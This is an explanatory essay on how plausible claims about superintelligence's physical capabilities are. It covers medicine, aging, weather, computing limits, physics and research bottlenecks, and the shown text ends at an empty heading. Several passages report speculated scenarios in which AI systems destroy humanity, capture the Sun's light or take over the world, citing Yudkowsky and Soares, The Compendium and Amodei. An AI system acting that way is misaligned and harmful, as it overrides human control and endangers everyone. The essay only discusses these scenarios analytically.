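# What a superintelligence could physically do: claims about disease, aging, weather and catastrophe, and how plausible they are

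## What has been claimed for a superintelligence, and what would make a claim plausible?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People have debated what generally intelligent machines would do to society for at least as long as artificial intelligence has been a research field, and some have made quite specific predictions about what a superintelligence could physically do. They have predicted that it could cure every disease, reverse aging, control the weather, build machines molecule by molecule, kill everyone on Earth or take stars apart for fuel. The people making such predictions include philosophers and some who run the companies that build today's most capable AI systems.

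The predictions are hard to compare because they involve different kinds of mind and use the word "could" loosely. It may mean that no law of physics forbids something, that some animal already does it, or that a laboratory will have it ready in ten years.

### Different minds under one name

Tim Urban's popular essay for the blog Wait But Why (2015) describes a superintelligence as an AI much smarter than any human in every area. He distinguishes quality of thought from speed, arguing that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still never learn to assemble an intricate model with tools. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold, describing a system more capable than large organisations of people. The economist Glen Weyl uses the word more broadly. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*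 (2025), he applies it to corporations, democracies and religions because they can do things that no single person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term widely known, chooses not to define it precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) because his argument there does not depend on an exact threshold.

Two definitions are precise enough to reason with. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a remote worker can, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, which work separately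 or together, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei repeats this definition in his 2026 essay on AI's dangers.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson imagine a mind with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power, restricted only by the laws of physics. They point out that any limit on this mind also applies to everything less intelligent. It would therefore apply to both Amodei's millions of fast copies and Weyl's corporations.

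Whatever powerful AI could do, the unlimited mind could do as well, but a failure by powerful AI would not show that the unlimited mind would fail too. Powerful AI might fail at a job because a few million copies are too few, and a larger mind might then succeed.

Here, "superintelligence" means a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work but still subject to physical law, and "powerful AI" has Amodei's narrower meaning. The discussion assumes that a superintelligence exists. Whether and when anyone will build one is a separate subject with a large literature.

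### The claims

The most confident predictions are about medicine. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases and therapies that would return the old and the sick to full youthful vigour. He pictures doctors regrowing the neurons an Alzheimer's patient has lost, and destroying every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. He also gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, but he gets that figure by assuming that rejuvenation works, so it is not evidence that rejuvenation would work.

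Amodei is more detailed and a little more cautious. Within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, he expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, and reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases. He also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years. But he thinks some rare and difficult cancers may persist, and the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. He admits that he has no rigorous method for these predictions and that they will almost certainly prove wrong in their details.

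By late 2026 Amodei had dropped most of these exceptions from his public statements. In September, Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported that he expected AI to help cure most diseases in five to ten years. Two months later, in remarks quoted in NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He was speaking in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). A chief executive who is selling shares has an obvious reason to leave out the qualifications. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI.

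Other heads of AI companies have made similar claims. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested AI could bring about the "end of disease". Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that in any favourable scenario a superintelligence would be able to handle almost all human diseases. 1news.az's *Musk* takes his words from a Russian news agency, so translation may have changed the wording. The difference between "all diseases" and "most diseases" matters because a single incurable condition would disprove the first claim, while the second could still be true if dozens were incurable.

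The claims about machines and stars come mainly from people who fear the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), tell a story in which a superintelligence destroys humanity and then pushes its technology as far as physics allows. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, discusses the story's technologies, which include tiny molecular machines, artificial versions of the ribosomes that assemble proteins in living cells, oceans boiled away as coolant, computers the size of stars, and stars mined for their hydrogen. Yudkowsky and Soares call the exact technologies speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would end up close to the physical limits, whatever it built. That judgement is about very capable minds in general, and it doesn't particularly support any one technology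 on the list.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, cites a scenario from *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and others, in which AI systems short of energy capture all the Sun's light and leave none for life on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists dangers of very fast AI progress that are closer to present technology, including bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology.

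In his second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei judges that millions of cooperating AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, but he rejects the view that they would inevitably, or even probably, choose to. The first judgement is about what the AIs could do and the second is about what they would choose to do, so they need separate evidence, and only the first is relevant here.

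Weather control has less scholarly support than any of these. It seems to be mostly a popular claim, and no scholarly writer on superintelligence appears to have defended it. *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a blogger's summary of Urban's essay, quotes him on "reprogramming the weather to protect the future of life on Earth". Serious proposals to alter the weather come from outside the debate about AI. *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* (Lapointe, 2026) describes one from June 2026, in which researchers suggest that meteorologists could in theory use small, well-timed doses of cloud seeding to push a storm like Hurricane Sandy off its path.

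Several researchers think these claims are exaggerated across the board. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI well beyond the human level, but they deny that a superintelligence would be omnipotent or certain to cure aging, reshape matter with nanobots, enclose a star to collect its energy or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. Some of them work for Hassabis, so this caution comes from the same company as the claim about the "end of disease". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world, where learning anything new takes sensors, satellites, microscopes and many cooperating people. This is a good objection to claims about a mind that only thinks, but it has less force against powerful AI as Amodei defines it, because his definition already includes laboratory equipment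 and human assistants.

### Four grades of plausibility

A person who cannot predict what a superintelligence would invent can still check a stated claim against physics and against what already exists. Urban would have regarded any attempt to sort these claims as hopeless. He writes in Wait But Why that a chimpanzee cannot understand that people built the skyscraper it is looking at, and that people would be in the same position towards a superintelligence, so "there is no way to know what ASI will do". This is a fair warning against guessing a superintelligence's designs, but a much weaker argument about its limits. The chimpanzee could not have foreseen the skyscraper, but the skyscraper is still subject to gravity and made of steel and concrete of finite strength. Checking a claim in this way has four possible results.

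A claim is least plausible when a well-tested law rules it out. Amodei gives two examples, travelling faster than light and unstirring a pudding. Jam stirred into a rice pudding won't separate if you stir the other way, because the mixed arrangements vastly outnumber the separated ones, and more intelligence does not change that. But this rules out only separation by stirring. A chemist with enough time and energy could separate the jam from the rice by other means. Similarly, a proof that nobody can predict something does not show that nobody can manage it. As a reader commented on Heninger and Johnson's essay about the limits of prediction, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, people also cope with weather they cannot foresee by preparing for whatever comes.

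An existence proof is something in nature or engineering that already does what a claim describes, which shows that it is possible. Birds, for example, showed that objects heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Amodei uses the same kind of argument for longevity when he notes that some turtles live 200 years. How much such an argument proves depends on how closely the example matches the claim. The turtles show that an animal body can last two centuries, but they don't settle whether a human body can.

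Sometimes nothing in the world does the job yet, but calculations from established science indicate that a proposed design would work. For example, engineers can add up the loads on an unbuilt bridge, compare them with the known strength of steel, and conclude with good reason that the bridge would stand. The main risk is that they left something out, such as the wind. A claim at this grade deserves more confidence than a guess, but less than a claim supported by a working example, as birds are for flight.

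The remaining claims are open, meaning that no known law forbids what they describe, but nobody has a design for it. One example is an extension cord that wastes no electricity at room temperature. Some materials carry current without loss when they are very cold or under enormous pressure, and physicists know of no law that prevents a cord from doing so in ordinary conditions, but nobody knows what to make it from. A superintelligence might find a design, but there may be none to find, and nobody can yet tell which. Writers on superintelligence are often tempted to count open claims as possible anyway, on the ground that a great enough mind would find a way.

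Even an existence proof does not supply a route, meaning a known sequence of steps from present technology to the claimed capability. The gene-editing technique CRISPR, for example, comes from a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. By Amodei's account, they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. He takes this as a sign that cleverer scientists would have realised it sooner, and in this case he is probably right. Birds were a less helpful example, because people who had watched them for thousands of years still could not build an aeroplane until they had light engines.

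### Why time is a separate question

A claim's plausibility grade does not show how long the work would take. The grade depends on physical laws and examples, which are the same for every planner, while the time depends on how many steps the work has and how fast each can go. Knowing more would not speed up many of the steps in medicine, because cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Amodei accepts that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

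Much of the argument over Amodei's 2026 prediction is only about the date. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such timelines as "complete BS", according to NDTV. His company had tried about 50 AI firms on a collection of 10,000 drug compounds, and none of them produced a working drug on its own. That result is evidence about the tools of the 2020s, but only weak evidence about a superintelligence. Drug companies also object that tests in animals and people, together with regulatory review, take up most of the 10 to 12 years that a new drug needs. This objection would still apply to a superintelligence, because designing a better molecule does not remove those steps. Neither objection is a reason to think that cancer is incurable, and someone could agree with Amodei that medicine can defeat the disease but still expect it to take fifty years.

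In other cases, physical law allows something but limits how soon it can happen. No known law forbids sending a probe to the Andromeda galaxy, but Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the journey would take at least that many years as measured from Earth, whoever designed the probe.

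## Which limits would bind any intelligence?

The speed of light sets a minimum time for any journey to Andromeda. A few other limits are just as general. If present physics is right, no design can get around them, so they would apply even to the unlimited mind that Heninger and Johnson imagine. Some of these limits are far beyond what people can already do, but in other fields engineers have closed most of the gap.

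### Light, energy and heat

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. This limit already affects computer design. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. Parts further apart than that cannot exchange a signal within a cycle. A fast mind spread over a large area would face similar delays. A message to the opposite side of the Earth needs at least 0.067 seconds to travel round the surface, and a mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would experience that as a wait of 11 minutes.

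No process creates or destroys energy, so a superintelligence would need fuel, sunlight or some other source for everything it did. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that a superintelligence's energy industry would look fairly familiar, because physicists understand the possible sources well.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny chance fluctuations. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of the atoms would look the same from outside. Jam stirred into porridge stays mixed because far more arrangements look mixed than separated. The law also means that an engine that takes in heat at a temperature T<sub>hot</sub> and gives off waste heat at T<sub>cold</sub> can turn at most 1 − T<sub>cold</sub>/T<sub>hot</sub> of that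 heat into work. With steam at 800 kelvin and a river at 300 kelvin, the limit is 62.5%. Good steam power stations already reach more than 40%, so no engineer, however intelligent, could double the work they get from the same heat between those two temperatures.

### What it costs to erase a bit

The second law also limits computing, because erasing information without storing it elsewhere produces heat. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer erases it by setting it to 0 whatever it held before. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that the basic laws of motion never turn two different starting states into the same final state, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must remain somewhere. If it has not gone into another memory cell, it has gone into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

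The amount follows in three steps:

1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely arrangements is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure halves the number of arrangements open to the memory cell, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2.
2. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.
3. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

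The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit at a given temperature. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked it out in 1961. At 300 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a warm room, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, or a billion joules a second, which is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second at that temperature.

Cooling a computer lowers this minimum energy use, but it saves energy overall only if the heat can go somewhere cold, such as deep space. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But if the computer is in a warm room, a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into that room. Even a refrigerator as efficient as thermodynamics allows would use enough energy to bring the total back to exactly the room-temperature minimum.

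### How far today's chips are from the limit

Present chips use far more energy than this. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (Whitelam, 2026) cites 10,000 to a million times kT for a simple logic operation in CMOS, the technology behind nearly all processors. A floating-point operation, the kind of arithmetic AI mostly depends on, takes more than 100 million times kT. At that rate, a gigawatt can power at most about 2 × 10²¹ floating-point operations a second.

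Much of the waste comes from how chips store and move information. A CMOS memory holds a bit as electric charge, and *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes much of the gap between actual energy use and the Landauer limit to discharging the capacitors. Erasing bits slowly does not always help. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment in which a common type of memory cell missed the limit even when the erasure took as long as it needed, because the researchers could not start the cell in thermal equilibrium. Ho and colleagues also count the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors and to hold each bit firmly enough that random heat does not flip it. Their rough estimate, which excludes designs that recover their energy, is that conventional chips could become about 200 times more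 efficient than those of 2023.

Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, note that chips would reach the Landauer limit by the end of this century at current rates of improvement, but they give reasons to think that no chip ever will. One reason is that theoretical work suggests the energy needed to erase a bit grows in proportion to the speed of erasure. If that holds for real memories, they say, standard CMOS would reach a physical limit within about two decades.

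Laboratory devices have come much closer to the Landauer limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. They moved the vortex back and forth but did not measure an erasure. Using simulations, they calculate that erasing the bit would take less than ten times the Landauer limit at that temperature. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* adds that this figure leaves out refrigeration, that one of the paper's three referees opposed publication, and that the most efficient bits would keep their information for less than a thousandth of a second. Whitelam objects that in earlier experiments of this kind, the cameras and amplifiers controlling the bit gave off far more heat than the bit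 did. He simulated a device and included the heat from its controls. A version that erased correctly more than 99.8% of the time gave off 77 kT in all, which is about 110 times the Landauer limit but still far less than an ordinary logic gate gives off.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because its output reveals its input. An AND gate gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which of the other three input pairs produced it. According to Lloyd, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. The gigawatt in the example therefore limits only the rate of erasures,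 and a reversible computer could do many more logical operations with the same power.

Reversible computing is at a very early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation. It combines reversible logic with voltages that rise and fall gradually, so that part of the energy flows back for reuse. The gradual changes make it slow. Designers could compensate by packing such chips more densely, since they run cooler, but that costs more. A reversible computer would also make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means erasing the wrong bit, which uses at least the energy set by the Landauer limit. A superintelligence could compute with far less energy than today's computers use, but nobody knows how to build a reliable computer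 that uses none.

### The most that any computer could do

Lloyd derived a limit on speed that holds even for reversible machines. In quantum mechanics, a system with an average energy of E joules takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so a computer with energy E can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly. Lloyd calculated a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer that used all of its mass as energy (E = mc²).

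Nobody knows how to build such a computer. All its matter would have to turn into energy while staying under perfect control, and Lloyd compares the resulting memory, at several hundred million degrees, to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atom, which might reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting information in and out would be a serious problem, since reading even 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion a second, would take thousands of years. Heat, wiring and errors would stop any foreseeable designer long before Lloyd's bound did, so the bound is of little use for judging claims about what a superintelligence could do.

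### Limits that come from mathematics

Even a computer with unlimited energy could not do some tasks. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The standard example, which Alan Turing analysed in 1936, is telling whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H could always do this correctly, a programmer could write a second program, D, that uses H to predict what a given program does when it receives its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's output is therefore wrong when D receives its own text, so H cannot exist. The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers any mind that runs on a computer, including a quantum computer.

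A superintelligence could still prove that many particular programs are free of faults, and it could write its own programs in a form that makes the proof easy, even though it could not have a method for checking every possible program.

Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. This problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems grows exponentially with their size, though nobody has proved it.

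Extra computing power helps little with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with their size. Take a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices that can be solved only by trying every combination, and suppose that each trial requires erasing one bit. A gigawatt at the Landauer limit would allow about 10³⁷ trials in a year, enough for 123 choices. Doubling the power would raise that to 124. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running since the Big Bang, would reach 227. A quantum computer could roughly double the number of choices, but nobody has found a quantum method that removes the exponential growth.

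Problems that are hard in the worst case can often be solved well enough in practice, because the cases people care about are seldom the worst ones and a good answer will often do when the best is out of reach. Mathematicians have found the exact shortest route through one set of 85,900 points, and for cities on a map, a method from the 1970s always gives a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in some simplified models, yet real proteins fold within seconds or less, and AI systems now predict many of their shapes. Cryptography is more resistant because designers choose problems whose typical cases seem hard, though nobody has proved that these problems have no shortcut.

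Another limit is that some positions in a game are lost however well the player plays. The Effective Altruism Forum post estimates that AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, would reliably lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. The estimate comes from adding up the usual values of the pieces, and the post reports no such games. A reader replied that chess is a narrow example and that richer games such as Go leave more room for superior skill. The world does offer far more options than a chessboard, but that doesn't show that a clever enough player can recover from every bad position.

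### Would a superintelligence find new physics?

All the physical limits above assume that present physics is right, and a superintelligence might discover that it is not. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that such a discovery would change little on the human scale, because physicists already know the fundamental laws behind biology, chemistry and technology. These laws, which he calls the Core Theory, are the Standard Model of particle physics together with Einstein's theory of gravity wherever gravity is not extremely strong.

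His argument starts with energy. Accelerators have tested the Core Theory in particle collisions at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, and the nuclear reactions inside the Sun no more than about 10⁸. In an effective field theory like this one, the influence of unknown high-energy processes shrinks rapidly at lower energies. So whatever happens above the tested range should barely affect how the known particles behave in a cell or an engine.

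The other possibility is an unknown particle, but to matter in everyday life it would have to interact with ordinary matter. Quantum field theory implies that any particle that does so can also appear when ordinary particles collide, and physicists have searched for such particles in collisions. Measurements of how a heavy particle called the Z boson decays leave room for the three known kinds of neutrino but for no other light particle that interacts at least as strongly. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the 10²¹ or so that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one hits anything. Heavier new particles could exist, but they would have to be very rare. Experiments also show that any undiscovered force acting over more than a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity, which is already far too weak for people to notice between two human bodies.

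Carroll leaves open what dark matter is, what happens at much higher energies and what deeper theory lies beneath the Core Theory. He also allows that his argument could fail if forces depended on the overall arrangement of matter in some unexpected way. And knowing the laws is very different from knowing all their consequences. His earlier blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), calls the way basic laws play out in complicated systems a "jagged and unpredictable frontier". For example, a material for the lossless extension cord might well exist without any new law. Similarly, chaos limits weather prediction even though the underlying laws are familiar.

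*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a blog about computational complexity, suggests that physicists after Newton probably believed they understood everyday physics too, yet satellite navigation now depends on relativity. Astronomers had confirmed Newton's law of gravity in great detail before they found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit it. Carroll answers this objection by saying that physicists could not tell from Newton's law where it would fail. It might have broken down at high speeds, at great distances or for some unusual kind of matter, and only experiments could show which. An effective field theory, however, specifies the energies at which it should work. This difference is real but doesn't settle the matter, because the specified range is reliable only if quantum mechanics, relativity and the principle that distant events do not directly affect each other are sound.

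Past discoveries in physics have brought both new powers and new limits. Before 1900, nobody could have guessed from chemistry how much energy atomic nuclei contain, and new physics made it possible to release that energy. Relativity barely changed the planetary orbits that Newton's law had predicted, but it made the speed of light a universal limit. Carroll also observes that the last fundamental discovery to find a use in technology was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. The particles that remain to be found either need a giant accelerator to produce and vanish almost at once, or barely interact with ordinary matter.

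Vinding argues in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* that technology would eventually meet some limits even if physicists are wrong about where they are. That is plausible, but it doesn't help us locate the limits. Carroll's argument is more useful because it covers a definite range. Disease, aging, weather and molecular machines all fall within that range, so a claim about any of them that depends on an undiscovered law deserves very little credence. New physics is more plausible for black holes or the early universe, though even there nobody has reason to expect it to be useful.

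### How much room is left above human ability

Physical limits leave room for thought much faster than ours. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates that existing hardware could run human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if matching one firing took a thousand switches in a row, a transistor could do it 10,000 times in the interval between firings. The estimate covers only carrying a signal, not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that calculation needed many more than a thousand steps in sequence. The estimate also assumes a program that can think, without which fast transistors are no help. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that physics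 may permit speeds millions or billions of times human, which goes well beyond this calculation.

Energy is a useful check on such figures. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is possible with that little power. At the brain's efficiency, a mind running 10,000 times faster would use about 200 kilowatts, and a gigawatt would support 5,000 such minds. At the same efficiency, a million copies running at 100 times human speed, near the top of Amodei's range for powerful AI, would need about two gigawatts, which a couple of large power stations already produce. Nobody has shown that silicon can match the brain's efficiency at this kind of work, and running faster may increase the energy each step uses.

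## How much can be achieved by thinking alone, and how much must wait for experiments?

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would still have to wait a day for a bacterial culture that takes a day to grow. To that mind, the day would feel like 27 years. How much such waits would slow a superintelligence depends on how much of a job is waiting and whether better planning could shorten it.

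### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei argues that a superior intelligence would not solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days, because even a country full of geniuses would have to build hardware and run experiments. He finds it just as implausible that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner.

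His own approach comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes. Economists call the extra output from one more pilot, with the number of planes unchanged, the marginal return to pilots. Similarly, the marginal returns to intelligence are how much more gets done on a task when more intelligence is applied to it and everything else stays the same. These returns may be high for some tasks and close to zero for others.

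Amodei lists five factors that could run short, as the planes do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. This applies to building hardware and talking to people as well as to growing cells.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
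- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their impact.
- Physical laws set limits such as the speed of light.

Of these limits, only physical laws are absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around much of the rest, so that the other factors hold powerful AI back heavily at first and less as the years pass. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or physicists might get the accelerator they need. But these workarounds also take time. Cells in a dish can replace an animal only after someone has checked that both give the same results.

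He thinks the returns to intelligence are high for the discoveries that matter most in biology. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck or money. He guesses that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. But a scientist with one famous discovery also attracts better students and equipment, which makes a second discovery easier, so the pattern is only modest evidence for the value of intelligence.

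### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how far faster thinking can speed up a project whose other parts stay the same. Suppose a share p of the project's time goes on work that a machine can accelerate, and the machine does that work s times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

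speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole computer. However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a ten-year research programme consists of four years of thought and six years of waiting for experiments, so that p is 0.4. If thought becomes 1,000 times faster, the four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the experiments still take six years, so the whole programme runs only about 1.7 times faster. Making thought a million times faster would save only about another day and a half.

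Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. By the formula, faster thinking alone could achieve this only if waiting now takes up no more than a tenth of the time. Many animal experiments take months and many human studies take years, so his forecast depends on changing the experiments as well as speeding up the thinking.

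Suppose the six years of waiting consist of twelve experiments lasting six months each. The researchers need three results, each building on the one before, and for each result they test four candidates in turn, the last of which works. With enough laboratory space they could test all four candidates at once, cutting the wait to three rounds, or 18 months. A better theorist who picked the right candidate every time would also need 18 months, but only a quarter of the equipment. Doing both would save no further time, because the three results still have to come in order.

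Those 18 months are the programme's serial experiment time, the time taken by experiments that must run one after another because each depends on the last. The researchers could shorten it only by finding a faster test or doing without one of the three results.

| Version of the programme | Thinking | Waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 years | 6 years | 1 |
| Thought 1,000 times faster | 1.5 days | 6 years | 1.7 |
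| The same, with four candidates tested at once | 1.5 days | 18 months | 6.6 |
| The same, with each test taking three months | 1.5 days | 9 months | 13 |

Testing many candidates at once works best when they would fail for different reasons. If each of twenty drugs has an independent one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If all twenty rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will probably all fail, and the researchers will need another round. Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. But he expects each to need some minimum number of attempts, because experimenters learn things that nobody could have deduced.

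### What the economic models add

Two recent economic models are fuller versions of the bottleneck argument. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some of which machines can do, and asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget should share its money among them. Progress in his model is proportional to a kind of average of the output of all the tasks:

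progress ∝ [∫ r(j)<sup>θ</sup> dj]<sup>1/θ</sup>

Here r(j) is the output of task j, and θ sets how much the weakest tasks limit the total. When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and the total rises without limit as the output of any one task grows. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for more. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one output rises to infinity, the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2.

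Jones assumes that θ is −1 and that a third of research spending goes on machines and other things besides labour. If machines then became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times under the bottleneck formula. The limit is higher in Jones's model because the laboratory can move all the money it spent on the machines' tasks to the remaining ones, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5.

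The limit on acceleration rises quickly as AI takes over more of the tasks that people do now. Even infinitely capable AI could accelerate progress at most 4-fold if it took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225-fold if it took over 90%. A tenfold acceleration requires it to take over roughly half. Jones concludes that the range of tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, since nearly all of that work is thinking, but thinks it might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

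Much depends on the value of θ, which Jones takes from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They found values below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they examined, and −1 was typical. That study compared teams of different people, so its results may not apply to machines. Jones also points out that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that one very fast tool does not transform a field, but weaker evidence about what a mind that could do all of an economist's thinking would achieve.

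His model also measures progress per dollar and has no experiments that must happen in order, so a laboratory with twice the money makes twice the progress. But the third result in the ten-year programme has to wait for the second, however much money is spent.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which covers everything that people can do without being physically present. A restaurant, for example, needs both a recipe and a cook, and better recipes help only so much if nobody does more cooking. When the two parts complement each other in this way, adding intelligence raises output by less and less, up to a limit set by the physical part. If one part can instead substitute for the other, output keeps growing as AI does.

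Kording and Marinescu assume that thinking and physical work are complements, using a figure from research on labour and machinery in manufacturing. To support this, they cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. Those findings cover only the human range, and a successful career depends on much besides intelligence. Their ceiling also assumes that the physical part stays the same size. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, expects AI to run large numbers of robots. That would raise the ceiling, but only as fast as people or robots could build more robots.

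Neither model gives a date for any particular technology. That would require estimating how much work the technology needs and how much of that work is waiting. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has tried this, although many people have estimated how capable AIs might become. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. This could give a useful upper limit. If a billion AIs no better than human experts could develop the technology in five years, a billion cleverer ones should need no longer.

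### How much can a mind infer from a little data?

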